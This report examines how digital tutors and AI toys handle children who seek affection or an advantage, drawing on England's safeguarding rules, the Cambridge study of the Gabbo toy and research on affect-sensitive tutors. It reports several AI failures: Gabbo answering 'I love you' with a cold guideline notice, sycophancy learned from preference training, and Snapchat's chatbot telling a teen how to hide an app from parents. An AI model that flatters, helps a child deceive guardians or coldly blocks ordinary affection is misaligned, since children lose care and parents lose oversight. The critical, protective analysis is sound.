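# Digital tutors and children who want affection or an advantage: what a tutor may grant and how to set its limits

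## What a child may want from a tutor without saying so

A digital tutor is software that teaches a pupil through dialogue. It sets a problem, comments on the pupil's attempt and sets another. Most digital tutors now run on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text until it can plausibly continue almost any piece of writing. A pupil can therefore ask about the same idea in several ways, or type something unrelated to the lesson and still get a fluent reply.

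Pupils' messages sometimes carry an unspoken request, something a child wants from the tutor but shows only by hints, tone, timing or repeated behaviour. In an invented example, a 12-year-old uses a maths tutor that the school provides. One evening the pupil writes, "Nobody explains it like you, can we stay a bit longer?" A week later the pupil writes, "Just tell my mum I finished." Neither message makes plain what the pupil wants. The people who build and buy the tutor need to work out whether it can safely grant such wishes when the user is under 18, and how to set its limits.

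### Affection and leverage

A child may want affection or leverage. Affection means being liked, loved, missed or comforted by the tutor. Leverage means an advantage over the tutor, an adult or another child. The request to stay longer looks like a wish for affection, and the request about mum looks like a wish for leverage.

A tutor that grants affection has to make some claim about itself ("I missed you too") that nobody can vouch for, and the child may come to rely on it. A tutor that grants an advantage may give only correct information, such as the answer to a homework question, and still harm the pupil's practice, a parent's understanding of how the homework is going, or a classmate.

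A pupil may also want an advantage over the tutor, adults or other children. From the tutor, the pupil may want the answer or an exception, such as skipping an exercise or having a fifth attempt at a test that allows three. Against adults, the pupil may want the tutor to take sides in a quarrel at home, keep something from a teacher or vouch for work that was never done. Against other children, the pupil may want a classmate's score, help with a hurtful message or a statement that they are the tutor's favourite.

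Real messages won't fit these categories neatly, because the categories describe wishes and one message can express several. A pupil who praises the tutor's explanations may also be hoping for the answers to the next page. "Just tell my mum I finished" could come from a pupil who avoided the work, or from one who is frightened of what happens at home when homework is late and wants protection.

Researchers have written far more about children seeking affection from chatbots than about children seeking an advantage. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) reviewed 35 studies in which under-18s used chatbots built on language models. Twenty of the studies reported children forming some kind of social tie with the chatbot. Only one, a study of adolescents, reported deliberate manipulation, in which young people baited or abused a chatbot to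 provoke an emotional reaction or prove their dominance. This difference is weak evidence of how often pupils seek an advantage, because the review was about children treating software as human, and a pupil can try to get an answer out of a tutor without doing that.

### Four replies

A tutor can grant the wish, acknowledge it without granting it, deflect it, or pass it to a person. Here is roughly what each would look like for the invented messages.

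| Reply | "…can we stay a bit longer?" | "Just tell my mum I finished." |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Granting | The session runs on, and the tutor adds that it loves their evenings together | The tutor reports to the mother that the work is complete |
| Acknowledging | The tutor replies that it's good the explanation worked, that the session ends here, and that the topic will be there tomorrow | The tutor replies that it can't report unfinished work as finished, and asks whether something is worrying the pupil about tonight |
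| Deflecting | The tutor returns to question 7 | The tutor returns to question 7 |
| Passing to a person | A teacher learns that the pupil keeps asking to stay | The tutor suggests a named member of staff, or alerts one |

A tutor can combine several of these. It can acknowledge a wish and pass it on in the same reply, and often should. A wish can also have more than one part. A pupil who asks to stay wants more time and perhaps also wants to be liked, and the tutor could allow one more problem without saying it is fond of the pupil. Whether the extra problem is harmless depends on how late it is and how many times the pupil has asked this week.

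Deflecting is the easiest reply to build, which is presumably the main reason to choose it. But it teaches the pupil that hinting doesn't help, and a child with something serious to hint at may stop. Passing the wish on to a person works only as well as that person handles it, and nobody may be available at ten at night.

### How the software comes to respond to a wish

A language model produces a reply piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of all the text before it. This process doesn't require a separate step in which the software determines that a pupil is lonely. Several things influence the reply even without such a step.

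The operator, the company or school that runs the tutor, writes instructions that the software puts ahead of everything the pupil types. These might tell the tutor to be cheerful, teach maths to pupils aged 11 to 14, and give hints before answers. The pupil normally never sees them. If the instructions call for warmth but include no rule about ending sessions, the tutor will probably agree warmly when a pupil asks it to stay longer.

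The conversation so far also shapes the tutor's reply. If the pupil typed "everyone's out again" ten minutes earlier, that line is still in the text and changes which replies are likely. Some products also store notes between sessions (a liking for football examples, tears over fractions) and add them to later conversations. A note can become outdated or record a bad guess as fact, and it then affects every later session.

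After a model has learned from text, developers commonly show people pairs of replies, ask which is better, and adjust the model towards the kind that people prefer. People tend to like replies that agree with them and make them feel good, so this pushes models towards sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. For example, "I'd love to stay!" could easily beat "It's time to stop". The person comparing them sees only one exchange and can't judge how forty such evenings would affect a 12-year-old.

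Finally, many products add separate programs that scan messages using their own criteria, block some replies and alert staff. A filter that looks for explicit talk of self-harm would miss both of the invented messages.

All of these guesses can be wrong, because the same words can express different wishes. A pupil who asks to stay might want more fractions, company, an excuse not to go downstairs, or to soften the tutor before asking for the answer. A pupil who writes "Just tell my mum I finished" may have finished, and may believe that the tutor sends reports home. The tutor has only what the child types, whereas a teacher who has taught the child for a year can also consider the child's face, yesterday's row in the corridor and what a colleague has said.

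Rare wishes are harder to guess correctly. Suppose (the numbers are made up) that 1,000 pupils across a large school system each send a message much like the request to stay, and that 50 of them chiefly want company. Suppose also that the tutor correctly identifies 80% of those 50 and wrongly picks out 10% of the rest. It will then respond to 40 pupils who wanted company and 95 who didn't, so about 70% of its guesses that a pupil wants company will be wrong. It will also miss the other 10 who wanted company and go on teaching them fractions. A better detector would make fewer of these mistakes but wouldn't eliminate them.

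Some mistakes do more harm than others, and that matters more than their number. If the tutor treats a pupil who wanted more fractions as lonely and replies with affection, it introduces a relationship the pupil never asked for. If it offers a kind word about the work, keeps to the finishing time and asks a plain question, it does little harm under any of the readings above. Asking "Have you finished, or is there a reason it needs to look finished?" also gets the tutor information it couldn't infer from six words. The case for granting affection therefore depends, at the very least, on guessing well, unlike the case for acknowledging.

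### Why a child treats the tutor as company

Jayathilake and Ma use a standard psychological account, from Epley and colleagues, of why people attribute human traits to things that aren't human. It names three causes. People understand an unfamiliar agent through what they know best, which is other people. They want to predict what it will do. They also want company, especially when they have little. A tutor that speaks in the first person, adjusts its hints and encourages a discouraged pupil contributes to all three, and much of this behaviour is simply good tutoring. One system in the review tracked more than 23 student states to adapt its help.

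Removing a tutor's friendly face may not do much to stop children from treating it as if it had human qualities. In ten of the 35 studies, children treated characters such as an emu, a tree and a lagoon this way. Jayathilake and Ma conclude that conversation alone can be enough to produce this response, and that machine-like visuals may therefore protect children less than designers assume. Their conclusion is plausible but goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Several of those characters had cartoon faces, voices or moving bodies, so the studies didn't isolate the effect of conversation.

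Children mostly understand that a chatbot is not alive. Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, introduced 37 children aged 6 to 10 to a "SmartBot" that could write and make pictures. About 95% understood that it was not alive, but their views varied on whether it could make decisions or have feelings. Eight studies in Jayathilake and Ma's review also describe children who know that a chatbot is a machine but treat it as if it had preferences. For example, a child explains that humans programmed the chatbot, then asks for its favourite colour. Such a child would learn nothing new from a notice that reads "I am an AI".

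Children's views of machines change with age, but not completely. According to *The robot that stayed*, a study of families living with a retired social robot, children of 3 to 5 often treat robots as alive, while children of 7 to 10 tend to recognise a machine but may still feel that it has a personality. *Ask Me Anything* (2025) describes a survey of parents in which Hoffman and colleagues also found that younger children were more likely to personify conversational software. *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings* (2023) cites research in which children credited voice assistants with intelligence and the ability to form friendships, though older children were less inclined to see social and emotional qualities in them.

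Despite that decline, a 12-year-old may still believe that AI has feelings. *Finnish 5th and 6th graders' misconceptions about Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that pupils of about that age commonly attributed human-like feelings or mental states to AI. Products encourage this through anthropomorphic design, the use of names, faces, voices or wording that make software seem to be a person with feelings. For example, the same paper cites a reply from Apple's assistant Siri that "virtual assistants have feelings too".

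Older children also use chatbots differently from younger ones. In Jayathilake and Ma's review, children of every age group asked chatbots getting-to-know-you questions, and some tested a chatbot's loyalty by checking what it remembered. Children shared intimate matters, including secrets, family conflicts and suicidal thoughts, only from middle childhood onwards. Only adolescents treated a chatbot as a romantic partner. So children start to have more to confide at about the age when they become less likely to think the machine is alive.

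Twelve, the invented pupil's age, was the most studied, with 21 of the 35 studies covering it. Other parts of the age pattern deserve less trust. The romantic finding comes from one study. Jayathilake and Ma also argue that the risks of confiding in a chatbot arrive earlier in childhood than the benefits, but their findings place enriching conversations in both middle childhood and adolescence, while their discussion places them only in adolescence. Most of the studies lasted one session or a few, so they can show that a child warms to a chatbot but not whether this grows into emotional dependence, which is reliance so strong that losing the system distresses the child or that the system displaces people. Researchers have begun to probe this dependence by comparing friend-like and openly artificial chatbots in studies with adolescents.

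A parent's presence may also change the experience. *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (2025) describes children telling stories with a chatbot, with a parent, and with both, while sensors tracked blood oxygen at the front of the brain. The paper reports a link between the children's beliefs and their brain responses. It suggests, as one possible explanation, that a child alone with the chatbot may work harder to figure out what sort of partner it is, and may feel more uneasy.

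### What England asks of teachers

Schools have dealt with pupils' unspoken wishes for much longer than software has, so their rules are the obvious standard for digital tutors. In England, two documents contain most of the relevant guidance. The Safer Recruitment Consortium's *Guidance for safer working practice* (2022) is advice that employers may adopt as their code of conduct. The Department for Education's *Keeping children safe in education 2026* (2026) is statutory guidance that schools and colleges must have regard to.

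The idea beneath the rules is the position of trust. Everyone who works with pupils in a school has power or influence over them through knowledge, role and authority, and the Safer Recruitment Consortium concludes that "the relationship cannot be one between equals". From this it follows that the adult carries the responsibility for the boundary, whatever the child does. Staff must not exploit the imbalance for personal advantage or gratification. (English criminal law has its own rule here: sexual activity with a child under 18 is an offence for an adult in a position of trust.)

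The Consortium says that pupils often become strongly attracted to a member of staff, and that the adult must avoid encouraging it. A member of staff who notices any sign of infatuation, "however small or seemingly insignificant", should report it immediately to the headteacher. The headteacher then makes a plan that preserves everyone's dignity, and thinks carefully about when to speak to the pupil and the parents. A headteacher who suspects that a pupil is infatuated with them should not handle it alone either, and should report it to the chair of governors.

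Similarly, staff may comfort a distressed pupil in a way that suits the child's age, but should always tell a colleague when and how they did it. They should give rewards under an agreed system and record them, so that no pupil becomes a favourite. The teachers' union NASUWT and the child-protection charity NSPCC both list being over-friendly and having favourites among "low-level concerns", meaning adult behaviour that does not meet the threshold for outside referral but that the school should still log and deal with. By that standard, a teacher who answered the invented pupil with "you're my favourite, stay as long as you like" would raise a low-level concern.

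Of the things a child may want, secrecy has the firmest rule. The Department for Education states that staff should never promise a child that they will tell nobody about a report of abuse. They can promise that only people who need to be involved will hear of it, starting with the safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for acting on concerns about a child's safety. This probably doesn't rule out all confidences, and a teacher may still keep quiet about a pupil's poem. Promising secrecy in advance is a problem because the adult doesn't yet know what the child will say.

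Staff should act on any concern at once and speak to the safeguarding lead, rather than assume that a colleague will. The school should record concerns, discussions and decisions in writing, with the reasons. The Department also asks for "professional curiosity", because children may not feel ready to tell anyone or may not recognise what is happening to them as harmful.

These rules also bear on the request about mum. A teacher can refuse to lie to a parent without reporting the pupil to that parent. When a school supports a child internally, the safeguarding lead considers whether to inform the parents, including whether doing so would put the child at additional risk. A tutor that automatically sent the mother "not finished, and asked me to say otherwise" would skip that assessment, which protects the frightened child.

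Teachers can still be warm with pupils, and there is good reason for them to be. *The influence of affective teacher-student relationships on students' school engagement and achievement* (Roorda et al., 2011) combined 99 studies from preschool to high school. Good relationships with teachers were associated with greater engagement in school (a medium to large association across 88,417 pupils) and with higher achievement (a small to medium one across 52,718). Some of the associations shrank after corrections for weaknesses in method but stayed statistically significant.

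Emslander, Holzberger and colleagues (2025), in *Teacher-Student Relationships and Student Outcomes*, combined 26 meta-analyses covering about 2.64 million pupils. They found large associations between teacher-student relationships and eight groups of outcomes, including achievement, motivation and well-being. The links looked stronger for middle and high school pupils. These are correlations, and some of the effect surely runs the other way, since pupils who do well may be easier to get on with. The warmth in these studies also comes from people who can notice that a child has stopped eating lunch, and the studies don't show that a warm tone from software has the same effect.

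### Where the comparison with a teacher breaks down

The teachers' rules need rethinking before they go into a tutor's instructions, because the reasons for them don't all apply to software in the same way. The rule on infatuation guards against an adult who might exploit the child, protects an innocent adult from misinterpretation, and spares the child hurt and embarrassment through early action. Software has no desires to gratify and no reputation to lose, so the second reason largely disappears and the first applies differently. The risk of hurt to the child is undiminished and arguably greater, because the child's bond with the tutor is parasocial, meaning that the child feels it towards a figure that cannot return it.

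The teachers' rules also rely on conscience and colleagues, which a digital tutor lacks. The Safer Recruitment Consortium expects staff to report themselves when their conduct falls short, and it can point to dismissal or a ban from teaching if they don't. A tutor can output an apology, but the threat of a ban doesn't influence it. The Department for Education assumes that no single practitioner can see the whole of a child's circumstances, so people have to share information. A tutor can share information only if somebody has built the connection and somebody reads what it sends.

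A child may also want more of the tutor's time. A human teacher has a bus to catch and another class to teach, so a pupil who asks them to stay longer needn't take a refusal as rejection. A digital tutor is available at any hour, so any limit on its time is someone's choice, and the pupil may well ask the reason for it.

The NSPCC lists one-to-one contact with a child in a secluded setting as an example of a low-level concern. A tutoring session in a bedroom always fits that description, but unlike a conversation in an empty classroom, it can leave a complete transcript. The transcript protects the child if a responsible adult reads it when it matters. If nobody does, the school has stored a disclosure without acting on it, which is arguably worse than having no record. However, a pupil who expects a teacher to read every line may stop hinting.

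Staff may not use their position to benefit themselves at a pupil's expense. A company that sells a digital tutor has a legitimate interest in selling it, and if schools judge the product by minutes of use, a pupil who asks to stay longer improves the company's figures. The company may also want a reputation for safety, and both interests can favour the same replies for years. But the pupil cannot tell which interest shaped a reply.

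A child has less power than the people behind a digital tutor, with less knowledge, control and accountability on the child's side of the chat. Although the child can insult the tutor, trick it or close the window, the supplier and the school hold the transcripts, write the hidden instructions and can change the tutor's manner overnight. The child can't hold anyone to account from inside the chat. The principle that the relationship is unequal therefore still applies, but the duty falls on the supplier and the school because there is nobody inside the tutor to bear it. When a tutor replies "I'd love to stay too", it makes a promise on behalf of people who have never met the pupil.

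Guidance for schools has been slow to treat one-sided attachment as a separate risk. *Designing AI responsibly for youth starts with systems design* (Adeloju, 2026) describes an Arizona State University team's review of guidance on generative AI from the US Department of Education, school districts and other bodies. The guidance often mentioned false output, bias and overreliance, but mentioned one-sided attachment far less. The essay gives no counts, so the size of the difference is unclear. England has its own safety standards for AI in schools.

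## The AI toy that answered "I love you" with a reminder of the rules

In March 2026 Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson of the University of Cambridge published *AI in the Early Years*, a report on toys that use generative AI to talk with children aged five and under. Companies often sell these toys as learning companions, though they are not quite digital tutors. In *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys*, Spichak (2026) reports that an estimated 22 million AI toys were sold worldwide in 2025, including 10 million for educational purposes. Goodacre and Gibson filmed young children offering affection to one such toy, and the recordings show that a refusal can go badly.

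They had little earlier research to build on. *A scoping review of children’s play with GenAI toys* found only seven eligible studies of toys for this age group among 346 search results. Those studies contained little or no evidence about how the toys affect children's development or mental health. Spichak notes that they date from 2019 to 2022, before language models were widespread.

The Cambridge team first surveyed people who work with young children. Nearly half did not know where to find reliable information on AI safety for that age group, and 69% said their sector needed more guidance, according to the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*. The researchers then held focus groups and workshops with practitioners and 19 leaders of children's charities. *Is it a friend, or is it a robot?*, a paper on a similar consultation, reports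 that people in the sector thought AI toys might help with language and communication, but that friendship was not a suitable role for the toys.

For the observations, the team filmed 14 children at London children's centres playing with Gabbo, a soft toy made by Curio Interactive. The study focused on areas with high levels of disadvantage. Afterwards the researchers interviewed each child and a parent, using a drawing activity to help them talk. Gabbo has no screen, and *Cambridge study suggests GenAI toys offer toddlers too little emotional support* (Restin, 2026) likens it to a blue Game Boy with legs. Its voice chatbot comes from OpenAI, according to Sim in *AI-Powered Toys Spark Child ‘Psychological Safety’ Concerns*.

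### What went wrong in three exchanges

A talking toy typically handles a child's words in stages. A microphone records the child, speech-recognition software turns the sound into text, and a language model produces a reply. Filters check the text for forbidden subjects, and a synthetic voice reads out whatever gets through. Whichever stage fails, the child hears only an odd remark, but a developer has to know which stage failed to fix it. The researchers observed Gabbo's behaviour without access to its internal workings, so identifying the causes involves some inference.

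One three-year-old told Gabbo, "I'm sad." The toy replied, "Don't worry! I'm a happy little bot. Let's keep the fun going," and asked what to talk about next. Dezeen's *AI toys could stunt emotional development of young children, study warns* reports that the toy misheard the child as saying "you're sad", and the reply makes sense as an answer to that. So this was mainly a speech-recognition error, and software better suited to three-year-olds' speech might have prevented it.

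The design made the error worse, though. Any speech recogniser will sometimes mishear a small child, but a toy could ask "Did you say you're sad?" whenever it detects a word like "sad". Asking would have been worthwhile even if the child had said "you're sad", since a three-year-old who calls a toy sad may be talking about themselves. Gabbo instead said it was happy and changed the subject. It also mistook parents' voices for the child's, and Restin adds that it didn't listen while talking and interrupted when children paused for a second.

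A five-year-old told Gabbo, "I love you." It answered, "As a friendly reminder, please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided," and asked how the child would like to proceed. The toy seems to have heard the words correctly. Restin attributes the reply to a "child-appropriate" filter on OpenAI's model, which fits the wording, although the exchange alone can't prove it. There is good reason to filter romantic talk on a children's toy, but a child cuddling the toy may also say "I love you", so a filter that relies on words will sometimes block ordinary affection. Gibson told Dezeen that the reply was perhaps "an instance of overcompensation".

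The wording is a separate fault. The text that replaced the blocked reply reads as if written for an adult customer. The researchers observed that it was not in language suited to a child and didn't explain why the subject was off limits. A more accurate filter would have spared this child the notice, but better replacement text would also help every other child who sets off the filter by mistake.

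Other toys have similar problems. *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a BBC test in which a soft toy for three-year-olds answered a question about sex with a crisis message about self-harm. The question called for a careful reply, but the toy gave one meant for a different problem. Nobody could find out who makes the toy, so a worried parent would have had nowhere to complain.

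In the third exchange, a three-year-old offered Gabbo an imaginary present. The toy said, "I can't open the present," and changed the subject. According to Restin, the same girl also tried to put it to bed, and it replied that it never got tired and was always ready for more fun. Nothing suggests that the toy misheard her or that a filter caused its replies. Its reply about the present was true, but it ended the game, because a game of pretend depends on both players ignoring that sort of truth.

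Gabbo could join in make-believe at other times. Restin describes a spaceship race in which the toy suggested a countdown and said "Three", the child said "Two, one", and the toy said "Blast off!" So the literal replies look like a gap in the design, although an unreliable model may also have contributed. Curio could have built the toy to accept an invisible present and to fall asleep when a child tucked it in. Falling asleep would also have been a kind way to end a session without anyone having to tell the child that time was up.

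### The harm in a bad refusal

Goodacre worries about what happens to a child's feelings after a toy refuses affection, even though refusing can look cautious because the toy avoids falsely claiming to love anyone. These toys often affirm their friendship with children who are only starting to learn what friendship means, so a child may take feelings and needs to the toy instead of to an adult. If the toy misreads them, it gives the child no comfort, and no adult finds out that the child needed any.

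Inviting affection and refusing it can therefore be parts of the same problem. A cheerful voice that is always ready for more fun encourages a child to confide, and when the child does, the toy responds with the guideline notice. The same notice from a duller toy would do less harm, because fewer children would have told it anything important.

The study offers only limited evidence that the harm happened. Several children became visibly frustrated when the toy seemed not to be listening. The researchers are properly cautious in saying that the reply to the sad child "may have signalled" that the sadness was unimportant. Parents took part in the play sessions, so an adult was there to help, and the team couldn't observe a child confiding in Gabbo alone. The child who received the guideline notice doesn't seem to have stopped liking the toy. Restin reports that the girl was four, that she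 was also the child in the spaceship race, and that she drew Gabbo dancing. She may not have understood the notice.

Many parents and educators worried about the opposite outcome, a parasocial relationship with the toy. One practitioner described the danger as a toy that children "think loves them back, but doesn't". The recordings gave some support to this worry, as children hugged and kissed Gabbo, said they loved it and, in one case, suggested a game of hide-and-seek. Goodacre cautioned that this might simply reflect vivid imaginations. Children also kiss ordinary teddies, and few adults see that as an unhealthy attachment.

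Parents' wishes give toymakers little reason to encourage the bond. In a poll by Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that rates media for families, only 22% of parents wanted AI toys to serve as companions and 56% explicitly didn't. The Childhood Trust's *Calls for safety standards in AI toys and a growing digital divide* reports that the Cambridge researchers want regulators to limit toys' ability to affirm friendship with young children. The researchers also want better emotional responses and more pretend play, so banning all warm language would not meet their aims.

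Goodacre's caution about imagination matters in practice because the toy can't reliably tell a child who is pretending from one who believes the toy loves them. The first wants a partner in the game, and the second needs a gentle correction. The guideline notice did neither, and the toy needs a reply that works for both children.

### Kurian's empathy gap

Two years before the toy study, Nomisha Kurian, also at Cambridge, offered a more general explanation for why such conversations go wrong in *‘No, Alexa, no!’* (Kurian, 2024), arguing that language models have an "empathy gap": they can imitate empathy skilfully because they have learned which words tend to go together, but they don't understand the feelings behind the words. The imitation can fail without warning when a situation or phrase differs from the patterns in their training text.

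She says children are more exposed to these failures than adults because they are still learning to speak, often phrase things in unusual ways, and confide more readily. She cites a 2022 study in which children disclosed more about their mental health to a small humanoid robot than to a human interviewer, apparently because they felt they wouldn't get into trouble for it.

Her title comes from an incident in 2021. A 10-year-old girl asked Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, for a challenge, and it told her to touch a penny to the exposed prongs of a half-inserted plug. The girl's mother shouted, "No, Alexa, no!" Alexa had found the challenge on the web. It had interpreted the request correctly, but nothing in the system accounted for the danger.

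In another incident, adults testing Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, posed as a 13-year-old who planned to lose her virginity to a 31-year-old, and the chatbot suggested candles and music. Another tester, posing as a teenager, told it that their parents wanted to delete the Snapchat app. It recommended talking honestly with the parents, then explained how to move the app to a device they wouldn't know about. That explanation offered an advantage over the parents, and the sensible advice before it may have made it more persuasive. Kurian also describes Microsoft's Bing chatbot becoming hostile to an adult who had corrected it about the year.

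These incidents are weaker evidence than they first appear. Only the Alexa case involved a real child, and Kurian says Alexa was not a large language model at the time. The My AI conversations came from adults looking for failures, so they show what responses a child could have received but not how often children received them. The incidents are also old for this technology, and the University of Cambridge's *AI Chatbots have shown they have an ‘empathy gap’* reports that Amazon and Snapchat both added safety measures afterwards. Part of Kurian's complaint is that companies made corrections only after putting children at risk.

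The empathy gap also only partly explains Gabbo's replies. It fits the reply to the imaginary present well, since the software produced a plausible sentence but missed what the child was doing. With the sad child, the software first transcribed the child's words incorrectly. The guideline notice probably came from a safeguard that people had added, so a model with a better grasp of emotion might have produced a warm reply that the filter then blocked.

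Kurian explains why a poor reply might hurt by citing the sociologist Sherry Turkle, who watched children feel rejected by robots. Turkle wrote that a rag doll can't actively reject a child, but when a sociable robot ignores children, they see it as "alive enough to mean it". If Turkle is right, a toy's cold reply hurts more after it has talked warmly for ten minutes.

Kurian proposes 28 questions for people who build, buy or study such systems. Developers could answer some of them right away by testing the system, such as how well it interprets children's speech and ambiguous phrases, and whether it can pick up signs of loneliness or fear and direct the child to human help. Others are matters of principle, such as what justifies using a chatbot instead of a person for a particular educational purpose. She also asks whether developers have involved children in the design. Trying Gabbo out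 with a few five-year-olds could well have exposed the guideline notice before the toy went on sale.

One of her questions, whether the system consistently asserts that it isn't human, needs care with young children. A developer who applied it strictly might approve of "I can't open the present", since that is honest about what the toy can do. A workable rule would let the toy join in a game the child has started, for example by pretending to unwrap an invisible box, but forbid it to claim feelings for the child. Developers will also have to decide in advance what the toy does when a game calls for such a claim, as when a child casts it as a baby and tells it to say "I love you, Mummy".

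### What 14 children cannot show

The researchers deliberately kept the study small so they could examine the play in detail. One recording is enough to show that a toy on sale could answer a five-year-old's "I love you" with a reminder of the rules. But a study of fourteen children is too small to show how often that happens, and the team didn't compare Gabbo with another toy or an ordinary teddy.

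These were also first encounters, with adults and a camera in the room. Like most of the chatbot studies that Jayathilake and Ma reviewed, the study was thus too short to provide evidence about emotional dependence. It also can't show whether a child who gets a strange answer stops confiding in the toy or in people.

Older children may react differently. In UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026), University of Washington researchers described eight children aged 6 to 11 who had played with three Curio toys. Judging by the headline, the children's curiosity was followed by frustration and antipathy. This group was even smaller, but its reactions are a reason not to assume that a 10-year-old would be as affectionate toward a talking toy as a preschooler is.

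### A better answer to "I love you"

Gibson doesn't think the toy should affirm love. She suggested to Dezeen that it might call the remark sweet, explain that it is a toy and a bot without feelings like the child's, and invite a hug. Here is another version, written only as an illustration and not tested with any child:

> "That's a kind thing to say! I'm a talking toy, so I don't have feelings. You can still hug me. Shall we ask a grown-up to play too?"

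The first sentence acknowledges what the child did. It describes the child's words and leaves out any reaction from the toy, such as "That makes me so happy!" (England's standards for AI in schools rule out wording that implies emotions.)

The second sentence gives a reason that has nothing to do with the child. "I don't love you" would be just as accurate but much crueller, because it sounds like a judgement on the five-year-old. Gibson's phrase about not having feelings "like you do" is softer, but a child could take it to mean that the toy has a different kind of feelings. The plainer version could still disappoint a child.

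That is why the child is given permission to hug the toy. The child can keep being affectionate without the toy having to return anything, and the permission works equally well if the child was only playing.

The last sentence brings in a person who can return the affection, without hinting that the child has done something wrong. It is a question, so the child can say no and go back to the spaceship. It would be too weak as a reply to "I'm sad", because then the toy should encourage the child more firmly to tell an adult.

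Gibson said that her own suggestion would need testing with families to see how they respond, and so would this one. Researchers could watch whether children then carry on playing, repeat "I love you" more insistently, or go quiet. They should test the reply on the tenth occasion as well as the first, because a child who hears the same four sentences every evening may come to treat them as another reminder of the rules.

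## Tutors that detect and respond to a learner's feelings

Gabbo misheard a sad three-year-old and cheerfully changed the subject. A digital tutor that noticed the sadness would seem clearly better. Tutors also have an extra reason to respond to feelings, because pupils who are bored or stuck often give up. A tutor that notices when they need encouragement, and gives it, may help them learn. If so, pupils would learn less from a tutor that ignores feelings in order to stay safe.

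Long before language models, researchers tested tutors that used affect detection, which means inferring a learner's emotional state from text, voice, face or behaviour. *I Feel Your Pain*, by D'Mello, Blanchard and colleagues, reviews six such projects. It gives few of the learners' ages, but many were probably university students. D'Mello and colleagues argue that feelings affect learning indirectly, by changing how people think. For example, a pupil worrying about failure has less working memory left for fractions.

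Unpleasant feelings can be useful too. In two experiments with 63 and 76 learners, on-screen characters contradicted each other about whether a scientific study had a flaw. Learners who became confused did substantially better on later tests, while the contradictions made no difference to the others. D'Mello and colleagues think the confused learners benefited from working to resolve their confusion. If so, a tutor that rushed to reassure every confused pupil might do some harm.

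### How AutoTutor guessed a mood and chose a reply

The best-known tutor that detects and responds to a learner's feelings is a version of AutoTutor that Sidney D'Mello, Arthur Graesser and colleagues built around 2010. AutoTutor teaches subjects such as physics and computer literacy through dialogue. It asks a hard question, compares the student's answer with the expected one, and gives hints and prompts until the answer is complete, which can take about 100 turns.

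D'Mello, Lehman and Graesser (2011), in *A Motivationally Supportive Affect-Sensitive AutoTutor*, averaged five small studies of what people feel while using AutoTutor. Learners were engaged in 24% of observations, bored in 18%, confused in 17% and frustrated in 13%. Other research had found emotions such as fear and disgust to be comparatively rare in learning sessions. So the new version was designed to detect boredom, confusion and frustration, with "neutral" as a fourth option.

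The software estimated the student's feeling separately from three sources: cues in the conversation, large body movements and facial features. It combined these estimates into a score for each feeling, giving more weight to sources that had identified that feeling accurately in earlier tests. It then adjusted the scores to reflect which feelings go together, so evidence of confusion raised the score for frustration and evidence of boredom lowered the score for engagement. The software guessed the feeling with the highest score and was right about half the time, compared with a quarter by chance.

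AutoTutor then based its reply on five things: its current guess about the student's emotion, its confidence in that guess, its previous guess, the student's ability so far and the quality of the latest answer. For example, if a generally strong student gave a weak answer and the guess had just changed from frustration to boredom, AutoTutor might say that the topic was getting old and offer to help the student finish it. An animated face and a synthetic voice expressed a matching emotion.

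The replies always blamed the material or the tutor rather than the student. The tutor might tell a bored student, "This stuff can be kind of dull sometimes", or admit to a confused one that it didn't always explain things clearly. None of the published examples told students what the software had inferred about them. That was sensible because the software guessed wrong half the time, and telling a student who isn't bored that the material is dull does little harm.

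AutoTutor gave a frustrated student more sympathy, but it chose the hint or question that followed without regard to the student's feelings.

### Who learned more

In the main experiment, which D'Mello and colleagues first reported in *A Time for Emoting* (2010), 84 university students used either the feeling-aware AutoTutor or the ordinary one. They took tests before and after two 30-minute sessions on different computing topics. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement each student made. A student who rose from 40% to 70% gained 30 of the 60 percentage points available and so scored 0.5.

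Students who started with little knowledge did no better with the feeling-aware tutor than with the ordinary one in the first session, but in the second they learned more with it, by about 0.7 of a standard deviation, a large effect. They also did better on related topics that the tutor hadn't covered. Students who started with more knowledge never benefited from the feeling-aware tutor, and in the first session they did worse with it.

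D'Mello, Lehman and Graesser conclude that a tutor shouldn't offer support until a student needs it. They suggest that stronger students may find a show of care irritating while they are working. This is plausible, but the evidence for a benefit comes from a small part of the data. Dividing 84 students by tutor and prior knowledge leaves about 21 in each group, and the advantage in learning the taught topics appeared in only one of two sessions.

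The experiment also can't show that detecting feelings helped. The two tutors differed in their remarks, faces and voices, and a tutor that made the same remarks at random might have done as well. A physics tutor called UNC-ITSPOKE was tested with a better control. Its developers gave one group extra explanation when learners sounded uncertain, a second group the same kind of explanation at random moments, and a third group none. The first group learned slightly more than the others, but the difference across 72 learners wasn't statistically significant. Errors in detecting uncertainty had reduced the tutor's chances to respond to it.

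### Results with children

The evidence for tutors that respond to feelings is weaker for learners under 18. In an experiment that D'Mello and colleagues describe, Burleson and Picard gave 61 children aged 11 to 13 a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, with an animated companion on the screen. For some children the companion used sensor data to copy their expressions and posture after a four-second delay, while for others its movements were prerecorded. The companion also gave either advice about the puzzle or encouragement, such as the idea that the mind is like a muscle.

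Neither copying nor encouragement made a significant difference to the children's perseverance, frustration, motivation or bond with the companion. When the researchers looked at girls and boys separately, girls who got both reported less frustration than girls who got only one. That comparison used groups of seven or eight children, so it needs repeating before anyone bases a design on it.

Encouragement from real teachers did slightly better, and it didn't require the software to detect pupils' feelings. In two small experiments with middle-school maths homework software, teachers recorded videos about why a difficult exercise mattered and why effort was worthwhile. Pupils' mood improved a little in the first experiment, and more pupils completed their homework in the second.

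Younger children might gain more from a bond because they learn so much through play with other people. *A Long-Term Study of Young Children's Rapport, Social Emulation, and Language Learning* (Kory-Westlund and Breazeal, 2019) covered 17 children aged 4 to 6 at two Boston-area preschools. Each child was due to have eight sessions of 10 to 15 minutes with Green, a furry robot that told stories and invited the child to tell some back. A hidden operator listened and triggered the robot's recorded speech and expressions, which avoided the speech-recognition errors that spoiled Gabbo's conversations.

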